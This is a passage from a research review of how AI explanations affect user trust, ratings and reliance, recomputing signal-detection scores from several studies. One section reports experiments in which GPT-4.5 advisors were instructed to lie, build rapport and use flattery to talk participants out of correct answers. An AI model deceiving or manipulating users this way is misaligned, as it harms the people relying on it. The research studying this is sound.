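The students ranked the robot with numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves, even though they found the numbers harder to understand. They assumed a formula was behind the numbers, and many thought they could use the numbers to find faults. The online workers ranked the robot with numbers below the one that announced its moves on everything except intelligence, where they had no significant preference among the three robots. Some thought the numbers looked intelligent because they couldn't understand them. One wrote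 that "anything that uses pure numbers is going to be more intelligent".

If incomprehensible numbers can make a robot seem clever, confusion can sometimes raise competence ratings. This is a problem for the idea that explanations raise ratings by making people feel that they understand. Feeling that they understand could raise some people's ratings while confusion raises others', or the effect could depend on the kind of explanation. But then a designer who makes an explanation clearer can't predict whether competence ratings will rise or fall.

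The evidence that numbers impress lay users is fairly weak. Lay users didn't rank the robot with numbers as significantly more intelligent than the others, and they had less confidence in it than in the robot that announced its moves. The students put the most faith in numbers overall, so training in AI doesn't obviously protect people from being impressed by them. But the two groups didn't differ significantly in how intelligent they thought the robot with numbers was. They differed over the robot that announced its moves, which the students ranked lower.

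Participants had to rank the robots without ties, so those who saw no difference in intelligence had to invent one and justify it in writing. No robot was silent, so the experiment can't show whether numbers are better than no explanation. A cleaner test would present the same feature weights as numbers to some lay users and in words to others. If both groups rated the system equally, the numerical form would not be the cause. Adding a group that saw scrambled numbers would show whether the content of the numbers mattered.

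### Explanations that take too long to check

People may also accept what an explanation says because they have decided that checking it isn't worth the trouble. Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argues that this is a choice, made by weighing the costs and benefits of doing the task against those of relying on the AI. In a simplified form, it makes sense to check an answer when:

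chance that the AI is wrong × chance that checking reveals it × cost of a wrong answer > effort of checking

A higher competence rating can discourage the checks that would correct it. Suppose a wrong answer costs someone $2, they think the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and checking would reveal every error. Checking an answer is then worth 20 cents to them. If an explanation convinces them that the AI is wrong only 5% of the time, checking is worth 10 cents, and they will do less of it.

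Vasconcelos tested the argument in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Overreliance on the AI depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to understand, and how much money was at stake. In some conditions, explanations reduced overreliance, which is hard to reconcile with the view that explanations always make people less critical.

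A maze solution is unusually easy to check. Someone given a marked route can trace it to see whether it runs into a wall, which is much quicker than solving the maze. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people make decisions only as far as they let people verify the answer. Fok and Weld add that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation looks like. For example, a heatmap doesn't make it easy to check whether a mole has been judged correctly.

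Other results also suggest that people rarely check an AI's reasoning. Bansal and colleagues asked participants how they had used the AI. In a sample of the replies, 138 people mentioned using the explanations, but only 17 of them had used them to check the AI's reasoning. Another 29 had used the highlighted words to read faster.

Buçinca and colleagues tried to make people think harder about an AI's suggestions. Participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a meal, helped by an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to request it. They relied less on wrong suggestions than participants who got the suggestion and explanation immediately. The improvement was mostly among people who enjoy mental effort, as one would expect if effort is the obstacle.

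But all this evidence is about reliance. Failing to check explains why people accept a wrong answer, but it doesn't by itself explain why they would think better of the system. Participants in the grayscale experiment could check the answers and usually caught the wrong ones, yet explanations still raised their ratings of the system's competence. So effort seems to explain overreliance well, but not that rise in ratings. The maze studies could be wrong about overreliance too. It would count against them if people still accepted just as many wrong answers when checking was easy and the reward for being right was large.

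### Why some studies find little effect

Some well-run experiments have found that explanations change very little. In the income experiment by Zhang and colleagues, explanations did not help people trust the model at the right times. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and colleagues, 2021) compared people working alone with people who saw an AI's predictions, with or without explanations. Predictions tended to make people more accurate, but there was no conclusive evidence that explanations improved accuracy further. Explanations also did not significantly change people's limited ability to tell when the AI was wrong.

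Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers measured. Alufaisan and colleagues tested whether people made better decisions, and Zhang and colleagues whether trust followed the model's certainty. An explanation could raise everyone's opinion of a system by the same amount and leave both measures unchanged. These results are therefore evidence against the idea that explanations help people decide, but only weak evidence against the claim that explanations raise competence ratings.

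However, explanations can also change behaviour with little effect on ratings. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations changed which recommendations people accepted, but most kinds barely changed how many people rated the AI as helpful. The change in acceptance was not visible in overall accuracy, which on beer reviews was 89% with a confidence score alone and 88% with an explanation of the AI's answer as well.

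The effect of explanations also depends on what the comparison group sees. In the diet app, people who saw no explanations had only the recommendation, while those in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues could always see how confident the AI was. A confidence score gives people a rough idea of when to trust an answer, so an explanation has less to add. Participants in that experiment were also told the correct answer after every question, so they could judge the AI by its record.

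Finally, tasks differ in how much people gain by accepting all of the AI's advice. They could gain a lot in Lai and Tan's deception experiment, where the AI far outperformed them. They could gain much less in the income experiment, where people alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, according to the summary by Bansal and colleagues. The same increase in acceptance could therefore look like a success in the deception experiment but make no visible difference in the income experiment.

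The studies differ in all of these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most. The clearest positive results tend to come from studies that used ratings and compared explanations with a bare answer. That pattern rests on a few studies, and the one by Nourani and colleagues shows that bad explanations can lower ratings.

### Separating the causes in one experiment

An experimenter could compare the causes directly by giving different groups the same answers with different explanations. The system should have a known defect, as in the grayscale experiment. Either every group should see the same confidence score, or no group should see one.

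| Suspected cause | What to vary | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | No explanation, an empty one or a real one | The empty explanation raises ratings no more than having none |
| Felt understanding | Whether people must explain how the system works before rating it | Felt understanding falls and competence ratings don't |
| Numbers | The same content in numbers or in words | Both versions get the same ratings |
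| Effort | How long the explanation takes to check, and the reward for being right | Easier checks and higher rewards leave acceptance of wrong answers unchanged |

People who have to explain how the system works may lower their ratings only because the exercise is unpleasant or makes them cautious. The experimenter should also give the exercise to some people who saw no explanations. If their ratings fall just as much, the drop is not evidence about how explanations affect ratings.

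The groups need to be much larger than those in the diet app study. Suppose each person gives one rating, and ratings typically differ between people by about one point on a scale of 1 to 5. The experimenter would need about 175 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.3 points, which is about the size of the rise in the grayscale experiment. Detecting a difference half that size between an empty explanation and a real one would take about 700 people per group. The need for such large groups may be why researchers have so often had to guess at the cause.

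## Scoring the acceptance of right and wrong answers separately

Two groups of people can accept the same share of an AI's answers but differ in how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people whether an AI had answered hard science problems correctly. One group saw only the AI's answers, and another also saw arguments for and against each answer. Both groups accepted 57.3% of the answers as correct. But the group that saw arguments accepted 67.7% of the right answers and 46.9% of the wrong ones, while the group that saw only answers accepted 60.4% of the right answers and 54.2% of the wrong ones.

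A rise in average trust is just as hard to interpret. Suppose an AI is right half the time, and adding explanations raises the share of its answers that people accept from 55% to 65%. If all the extra answers they accept are right, the explanations gave people useful information, but if half of those answers are wrong, the explanations only made people more willing to accept answers in general.

### Sensitivity and bias

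Telling information from persuasion takes two numbers:

H = right answers accepted ÷ right answers shown

F = wrong answers accepted ÷ wrong answers shown

The letters stand for "hits" and "false alarms", which are terms from signal detection theory, a method that psychologists borrowed from radar research. The theory assumes that every answer strikes the user as more or less convincing, and that the user accepts any answer above some personal threshold. Right answers may be more convincing on average, but the two kinds overlap, so users make mistakes wherever they put the threshold. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is how far apart right and wrong answers are in how convincing they seem. Bias, written c, is where the user puts the threshold:

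d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) ÷ 2

Here z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 31% becomes about −0.5, 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes about 0.5 and 84% becomes about 1. If d' is 0, the user accepts wrong answers as often as right ones. If c is 0, the threshold is halfway between a typical right answer and a typical wrong one. A negative c means the user accepts answers readily.

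For example, someone who accepts 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones has a d' of 1 and a c of −0.5. If they become stricter without getting any better at judging answers, they might accept 69% of right answers and 31% of wrong ones. Their d' is still 1, but c has moved to 0. Subtracting F from H would give 34 points before the change and 38 after, which looks like a small improvement in judgment although only the threshold moved.

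An explanation that only persuades makes c more negative without changing d', while one that informs raises d'. Many explanations probably both persuade and inform to some degree. The two scores don't show why an explanation persuades, and they measure acceptance, so researchers studying competence ratings still have to ask users for them.

### Five ways of presenting the same answers

Palod and colleagues recruited high school graduates online and gave each eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. The AI had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment, plus a base payment of $3. Most knew enough school science to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problems, so they were close to lay users.

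The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that shows its full reasoning trace. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw the trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation arguing that the answer was correct, or a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against it. Other language models wrote the summaries and explanations.

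The paper reports the percentages below but not d' or c, which come from putting its percentages into the formulas above.

| Shown with the answer | H (%) | F (%) | Sensitivity d' | Bias c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0 | 58.0 | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 0.39 | −0.22 |
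| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 0.54 | −0.19 |

People who saw only answers could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. This ability, called sensitivity, was much higher in people who also saw traces or two-sided explanations, and nearly equal in those two groups. These two groups differed mainly in bias, or how readily they accepted answers. People who saw two-sided explanations accepted answers about as readily as people who saw only answers, while people who saw traces accepted them more readily.

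Whether traces or two-sided explanations are better depends on how often the AI is right. In the experiment it was right half the time, and both groups judged 60.4% of the answers correctly. If it had been right 90% of the time, and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, those with traces would have judged 72% of answers correctly and those with two-sided explanations 66%. With an AI that was right only 25% of the time, the figures would have been 53% with traces and 57% with two-sided explanations. These rates might not hold, though, because people might become more or less trusting if they noticed how good the AI was.

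### Comparing the paper's claims with its tables

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and raise acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. Their own numbers don't support this for traces. With traces, acceptance of right answers rose by 14.6 percentage points and acceptance of wrong ones fell by 0.2 points. The claim fits one-sided explanations better, because acceptance of wrong answers rose by 3.8 points, but acceptance of right answers rose by 13.6 points, so even those explanations seem to have carried some information.

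People who saw summaries accepted more right answers than people who saw only answers (66.0% against 60.4%) and fewer wrong ones (51.0% against 54.2%). The paper, however, states that two-sided explanations were the only kind that led to both improvements.

Part of the confusion comes from the paper's main measure, "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw only answers, compared with 43.9% with one-sided explanations, 43.6% with summaries, 41.9% with traces and 40.9% with two-sided explanations. Yet the researchers write in the introduction that traces and one-sided explanations increased it. In a footnote, they attribute the answer-only result to participants knowing too little to judge an answer on its own. But they assigned participants to groups at random, so the other groups should have known about as little, and if those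 groups judged answers better with explanations, the explanations helped.

False trust also depends on the AI's accuracy. If the AI had been right on 90% of the problems, the people who saw only answers would have had a false trust of about 9%, even if they judged the answers in the same way. Comparing false trust between studies is therefore misleading unless the AIs were equally accurate. The AI's accuracy isn't part of how H and F are calculated.

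However, the experiment is too small to settle much. Each H and F is based on about 100 judgments, so its margin of error is about 10 points. The margin for a difference between two groups is about 14 points. The rise in acceptance of right answers with traces barely exceeds that, and none of the differences in acceptance of wrong answers do. The largest difference in d' is about 0.4, with a margin of about 0.5. All these margins are too narrow, because they treat each person's judgments as independent of one another. We therefore can't tell from the tables whether two-sided explanations are better than traces or only as good.

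One table in the paper gives slightly different percentages from those above for the acceptance of right answers, with 75.0% for one-sided explanations, 64.6% for summaries and 76.0% for traces. Using that table would change each d' by less than 0.1.

### Who benefited, and who found the explanations helpful

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem. On problems they said they couldn't solve, where they were most like lay users, participants shown traces judged 58.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 57.0% for summaries, 56.7% for two-sided explanations, 51.2% for one-sided explanations and 46.7% for answers alone. Participants shown traces also had the lowest false trust on these problems. The paper recommends two-sided explanations for such users, but bases this on a comparison with summaries.

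Two-sided explanations did best on problems that people thought they could solve with more time, where 64.0% of judgments were correct. This makes some sense, since it takes knowledge to tell a strong objection from a weak one. In one of the paper's examples, the AI evaluated an integral correctly, and the arguments against its answer only listed mistakes that someone could make, such as forgetting a factor of one half. A reader who can't follow the calculation can't tell that the AI made none of them.

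Participants said that 83.0% of the one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the traces. People were most satisfied with the one-sided explanations, even though these came from a different model that received the answer and had to justify it, and so were the least related to how the AI had found the answer.

People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones (they had higher sensitivity) when they didn't find the trace helpful. The published percentages imply that people accepted about 84% of wrong answers when they called the trace helpful and about 22% when they didn't. For right answers, the figures were about 89% and 53%. Perhaps a visibly muddled trace makes people suspicious. But the researchers asked about helpfulness after participants had judged the answer, and people who had already rejected it may have been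 less willing to say that the reasoning helped.

### An earlier attempt to show both sides

In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found a clearer case of persuasion, in which explanations made people accept more of an AI's recommendations, whether those were right or wrong. Highlighting the words supporting each side of a review looked promising in their pilot, but it did not significantly change people's accuracy in the main study.

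They also tried showing the other side only when the AI was unsure. For each kind of review, they split 50 examples at the AI's median confidence, which was about 89%. The less confident half contained seven of the AI's eight mistakes. People agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, as the researchers had hoped, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

This may be because the AI was right on 18 of the 25 reviews in the less confident half, so general suspicion would lead people to reject more right answers than wrong ones. People needed to know which seven to reject. A warning that makes them equally wary of all 25 answers changes c, but d' rises only if something helps them tell the seven wrong answers from the 18 right ones.

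### Explanations compared with links to sources

A later experiment found the same pattern with language models. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions each and showed them answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Each question had two possible answers. Theta was wrong half the time, and the researchers didn't tell participants which answers were right. Each person saw right and wrong answers with an explanation, with three clickable sources, with both, and with neither. The researchers registered their analysis plan before collecting data.

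They measured how often people's final answers agreed with Theta's. The percentages below are theirs, and d' and c again come from the formulas above.

| Shown with the answer | H (%) | F (%) | Sensitivity d' | Bias c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9 | 76.9 | 0.10 | −0.79 |

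A negative d' means that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This comes from the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues drew questions from children's books of surprising facts and kept those that most people in a pilot got wrong. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta's wrong answers often matched what people already believed, so some of the agreement wasn't reliance. The differences in d' between rows are more informative than the individual values.

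Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11.0 points and with wrong answers by 4.6. Bias changed by −0.25, very close to the −0.24 for one-sided explanations in the experiment by Palod and colleagues. Sensitivity rose by 0.17, about the size of its standard error, so the rise could easily be chance. The two studies provide fairly consistent evidence that an explanation arguing for an answer makes people readier to accept it, but neither shows whether it also helps them judge if the answer is right.

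Sources, by contrast, raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, so sensitivity rose by about half a point while bias hardly changed. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, which reversed most of the drop that the sources had produced, although agreement with right answers rose too.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source, while 45 clicked on at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. People who click may be more careful anyway, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the links. The sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, whereas dead or invented links might reassure people without giving them anything to check.

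Ratings alone would not have shown this, because an explanation raised them about as much for wrong answers as for right ones. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether Theta's response gave a good justification for its answer. An explanation raised the average from 2.58 to 5.52 when the answer was right and from 2.81 to 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations also made people less likely to have follow-up questions. Among people who received a wrong answer and no sources, 65.3% wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask when the response had no explanation, compared with 27.6% when it had one.

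Three of the 12 explanations of Theta's wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which puts the share at about half. People still agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, so the gap may partly reflect the three questions involved.

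### Noticing that the reasoning is flawed

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested which flaws people notice in a model's reasoning. Each of 800 participants saw one picture of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about it, and the model's verdict on whether something was morally acceptable. Some saw reasoning that the researchers had checked for errors, while others saw a version that the researchers had deliberately given a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system.

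In this experiment, a hit means flagging flawed reasoning, and a false alarm means flagging clean reasoning. The d' values, which again are not from the paper, compare each flawed version with the clean one.

| Reasoning | Flagged an error (%) | Sensitivity d' | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5 | not applicable | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4 | 0.75 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0 | 1.51 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
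| Invented detail | 66.3 | 1.44 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Participants caught most contradictions and inventions but missed about 60% of the omissions. To notice an omission, a reader has to think of something that isn't on the page. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some omitted steps may also have been too obvious to need stating, in which case participants had good reason not to call them errors.

These d' values are much higher than those in the science experiment, but the task was easier. Participants knew there might be an error and had to look for one, while someone reading a chatbot's reply at home gets no such prompt. Finding a flaw in the reasoning also differs from finding that the answer is wrong.

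Trust fell by about a point when the reasoning contained contradictions or inventions, mainly among people who noticed the flaws. Those who flagged a real flaw rated their trust at 1.99 on average, compared with 3.12 among those who missed it and 3.23 for reasoning without flaws. Participants always answered the question about errors first, which may have made those who had just reported an error less willing to say they trusted the system.

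People also judged the reasoning partly by its conclusion. When the verdict matched the dataset's label, 4% of participants flagged an error in clean reasoning, compared with 27% when it didn't match. This may have been reasonable, since a conclusion that seems wrong is evidence of a mistake somewhere. Palod and colleagues similarly found that people who called a trace helpful usually accepted its answer. Both studies link people's opinion of the reasoning to their opinion of the answer, but neither can show which comes first.

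Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the explanations, using words such as "might" in hedged ones and "definitely" in confident ones. Participants flagged errors in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Average trust hardly changed, at 2.56, 2.70 and 2.70 respectively. The researchers conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny.

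A confident tone may only have raised the threshold for reporting an error. People flagged about 58% of flawed explanations across all three kinds of flaw, but the three figures for tone average only 46%, so they seem to include clean explanations, where flagging an error is a mistake. If a confident tone makes people report fewer errors of every kind, whether or not the errors are real, it changes bias and not sensitivity. The drop was largest for omissions, which suggests that people missed some real errors. But without separate false alarm rates for each tone, nobody can calculate d', the measure of sensitivity.

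The study can't show whether reasoning persuades people, because every participant saw some. Its results are compatible with traces being informative, as the acceptance rates from Palod and colleagues hint, if the AI's mistakes leave visible contradictions or fabrications. A wrong answer caused by a skipped step would be harder to catch. Park and colleagues separately checked the reasoning of six models and found that omissions were the most common flaw.

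The same two scores help in judging an AI that checks explanations. Park and colleagues asked a model to look for errors using three prompts. With a list of error types, it caught 79% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 20% of the clean explanations. With a prompt aimed at omissions, it caught 90% but wrongly flagged 50%. The second prompt caught more omissions mostly because it made the model more likely to flag any explanation, and its d' was lower, at 1.28 against 1.65.

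### Rating an answer instead of accepting it

H and F require only yes-or-no judgments, but people can also estimate how likely an answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people for such estimates on multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and trivia questions answered by GPT-4o. The models are old now, but it still matters what people can infer from a model's wording.

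The researchers compared people's ratings with the model's own confidence, which is the probability the model gives to its answer and which users normally don't see. To measure how well either one separated right answers from wrong ones, they used the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An AUC can be put on the same scale as the earlier results, provided that the bell curves for right and wrong answers are equally wide:

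d' = √2 × z(AUC)

| Model | People's AUC | Model's AUC | People's d' | Model's d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.602 | 0.746 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 0.592 | 0.781 | 0.33 | 1.10 |

People who read the models' ordinary explanations had a d' of about 0.33, a little below the 0.44 for one-sided explanations in the science experiment. The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones far better than these readers did. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the models' useful information about when they were likely to be wrong.

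People also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. Steyvers and colleagues measured this by sorting the ratings into bands, comparing the average rating in each band with the share of correct answers, and averaging the gaps. The comparison was somewhat unfair to participants because the researchers deliberately chose questions across the whole range of the models' confidence, which left the models right only 50% to 55% of the time. Someone with a fair idea of how these models usually performed would probably have been too optimistic as well.

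Participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model would have been right in 39%. The study is therefore a good match for lay users, and it shows why accepting advice can be sensible even for people who can't judge it.

In another experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation. The shortest version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Short explanations made people more confident in the answer than this phrase alone did, and long ones made them more confident still. But longer explanations didn't help people judge whether the answer was right. AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the phrase alone, with moderate evidence that there was no real difference.

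Palod and colleagues' participants had higher sensitivity in every group that saw an explanation, which seems to conflict with this result, though the differences they found could be due to chance. The two studies also used different materials. Steyvers and colleagues told the models how sure to sound, whatever their actual confidence, so an explanation could express doubt about an answer the model was sure of. Explanations written this way may carry less information than a trace the model produced while working on the problem.

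People gave much lower ratings when the wording was "I am not sure" than when it was "I am somewhat sure", and higher ratings when it was "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence by keeping only the ratings for which the two happened to match. In this selected set, people's ratings were closer to the models' real accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones, for all three models.

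A phrase that varies with the model's confidence can therefore raise sensitivity, whereas the same phrase attached to every answer can only move the threshold. But nobody in the study used a model that consistently worded its answers this way. People who did might learn to rely on the phrases more, or stop reading them.

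## Following ratings and reliance through a run of errors

Sensitivity and bias describe how people treat answers one at a time. They don't show whether someone who has just seen four wrong answers trusts the fifth less. Trust has to fall like this for errors to correct a rating that explanations have inflated.

An error can lower a rating only if the user finds out about it. Leaving aside right answers that the user mistakes for wrong ones, the accuracy a user sees is:

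apparent accuracy = actual accuracy + error rate × share of errors missed

Suppose the mole app is right 70% of the time and its user misses two thirds of its errors. The app then seems right 90% of the time. A rating of 90 would fit everything the user has seen but would be 20 points too high. More experience wouldn't correct the rating, because the user would keep missing the same share of errors.

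### Four wrong answers in a row

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which they controlled how often an advisor was right. In Experiment 1, 123 American psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One question was whether the water level in a pool would rise or fall if someone took a rock out of a floating canoe and put it in the pool. Participants got 49% of the questions right, no better than guessing.

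Each participant then discussed five of the questions by text message with the advisor, which was the language model GPT-4.5. On the first four questions, the advisor argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. Participants gave a new answer after each conversation and then saw the correct one. Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students who never saw the correct answers. These are the percentages who ended up with the advisor's answer on the fifth question:

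| Advisor's first four answers | With outcome feedback (%) | Without outcome feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 95 | 90 |
| Half right | 80 | 88 |
| All wrong | 61 | 89 |

Without feedback, four wrong answers cost the advisor nothing. With feedback they cost it a lot, but it still won over 61% of participants.

The 61% is less alarming than it looks, because the fifth question was one that each participant had felt especially unsure about, with an average confidence of 21%. People that unsure change their minds easily, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. On the earlier questions, where average confidence was 91%, participants who disagreed with the always-wrong advisor switched to its answer less often over time, from 56% on the first question to 35% on the fourth. They seem to have learned to resist its advice, but only when they had a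 view of their own.

Participants also had reason to doubt themselves. The researchers chose the first four questions so that each participant had confidently got two right and two wrong. Participants with the always-wrong advisor therefore learned that it had been wrong four times and they had been wrong twice. The advisor had the worse record, but following it on the fifth question did little harm to accuracy on average, because it was right about half the time on that question. Across all three groups, accuracy on the fifth question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it.

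### Talking people out of right answers

Experiment 3 was a harder test. It assigned 420 students at random to get feedback or not, whereas Experiments 1 and 2 had taken place at different times. The fifth question was now the one that the participant had most confidently got right, with an average confidence of 95%, and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. Everyone who switched was therefore overrelying on it. About half the participants had conversations, and the rest saw only a one-line hint that named an answer. These are the percentages who gave up their right answer:

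| Advisor's first four answers | Conversation, feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 67 | 38 | 25 | 19 |
| All wrong | 21 | 48 | 6 | 16 |

In conversations without feedback, the always-wrong advisor did better than the always-right one, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Nearly half of the people who talked to it gave up an answer they had been almost certain of.

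Feedback protected people from an advisor that had always been wrong, but it made them more likely to follow the first wrong advice from one that had always been right (67% with feedback, 38% without). Jones and colleagues don't report a test of this difference, but with about 50 people per group it is roughly three times its standard error. The difference fits poorly with their conclusion that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. That conclusion may hold for questions people are unsure about, where reliance was already close to its maximum.

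Following the always-right advisor was reasonable, though it turned out badly, because the advisor had been right all four times before and had twice corrected an answer the participant was sure of. Participants' certainty was also unreliable, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence across the four experiments were wrong. With outcome feedback, people rely on a system according to its record, but they can't tell from the record which answer will be the exception.

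### What the conversation added

The comparison between conversations and hints is these experiments' closest comparison of answers with and without explanations. Conversations persuaded 42% of participants, and hints persuaded 17%. A good record helped both, and it did not help conversations significantly more on the researchers' main measure. The effect of conversation therefore seems to add to the effect of the record. An advisor with four exposed errors still persuaded 21% of people through conversation, but only 6% through hints.

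A conversation involves more than an explanation. The advisor could answer objections, and the researchers had told it that its only goal was to get participants to choose its assigned answer, that it could lie, and that it should try to build rapport. An ordinary assistant that makes an honest mistake may argue less forcefully or back down when the user objects. When the AI advisors disagreed with participants, they won 71% of the time if they held their position and 8% if they conceded.

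Jones and colleagues also had a language model label the tactics in each conversation. Advisors that used flattery in their first message were more likely to succeed. Calculations and appeals to scientific principles, which most resemble explanations, did not reliably predict success. The researchers did not assign these tactics, so flattery may not have caused the success. Still, the advisor's reasons may account for only part of its advantage over a hint.

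The conversations did contain some useful information. Participants in Experiment 3 were confident about the first four questions. When they disagreed with the advisor on these questions, those who had conversations but no feedback adopted its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. For those who got hints and no feedback, the rates were 25% and 32%. Treating these rates as hits and false alarms gives a d' of about 0.93 for conversations and −0.21 for hints. People who thought they knew the answer could apparently use a conversation to test the advisor's claim.

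Correct advice was no more persuasive than incorrect advice on the questions that people were least sure about in Experiments 1 and 2. The same is probably true for a lay user asking about a mole.

In Experiment 4, 263 people recruited online got advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone got feedback. On the last question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisors persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. They often knew no more than the people they advised, and their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. Perhaps their weak explanations undid the benefit of a good record. That would fit the grayscale experiment, where a system with poor explanations got lower competence ratings even when its answers were right.

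### What users said about the advisor

After the fifth question, participants rated the advisor from 1 to 7. They said how often it had said things that were wrong, which is close to a competence rating, and how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, which is closer to trust. These are the averages from Experiments 1 and 2:

| Advisor's first four answers | Said wrong things, feedback | Said wrong things, no feedback | Would follow, feedback | Would follow, no feedback |
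|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Half right | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| All wrong | 5.6 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.9 |

When participants received feedback, both ratings followed the advisor's record. Without feedback, they noticed that something was wrong but couldn't tell an advisor that was wrong half the time from one that was always wrong. Their willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly between groups.

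Participants without feedback also resisted many individual false claims. During the first four questions of Experiment 2, they sided with the always-wrong advisor in 53% of disagreements and with the always-right one in 83%. On the fifth question, the two were equally persuasive. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. If so, suspecting an error does not lower users' later reliance unless someone confirms the error.

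The always-wrong advisor in Experiment 1 scored only 2.5 out of 7 for being worth following, yet 61% of people had just followed it. The researchers interpret this as a gap between what people know and what they do. The order of events may explain part of the gap, because participants rated the advisor after seeing the correct answer to the fifth question and so had more evidence against it than when they decided whether to follow it. They may also have thought it a poor source of advice in general and still preferred it to guessing.

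People may give an advisor a low trust rating because they suspect deception, even if they think it is capable. Participants who had the always-wrong advisor thought it about equally likely that it had made mistakes (5.7) and that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.9).

Participants in Experiment 3 relied more on conversations than on hints, even though they thought the conversational advisor was more likely to be mistaken. They also found it more persuasive and likeable. Researchers who measure only reliance could easily misread this as evidence that conversation made the advisor seem more competent.

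### Fifteen moles and no diagnosis

Ventura and colleagues followed overall and case-by-case ratings through a series of skin-lesion predictions. Each participant saw one of five sets of 15 cases. Every set contained at least one melanoma that the system missed and one harmless lesion that it called dangerous, as well as an error made with high confidence. The researchers apparently did not show participants the correct diagnoses or otherwise point out the errors.

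Overall trust hardly changed, averaging 3.93 before the cases and 3.89 after on a 30-item questionnaire scored from 1 to 5. A separate rating of how well the system performed, which is closer to a competence rating, went from 5.34 to 5.42 out of 7. Trust in individual predictions fell by about 0.2 points per case on a 100-point scale, or 3 points over the whole series, but this trend was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for differences between the groups.

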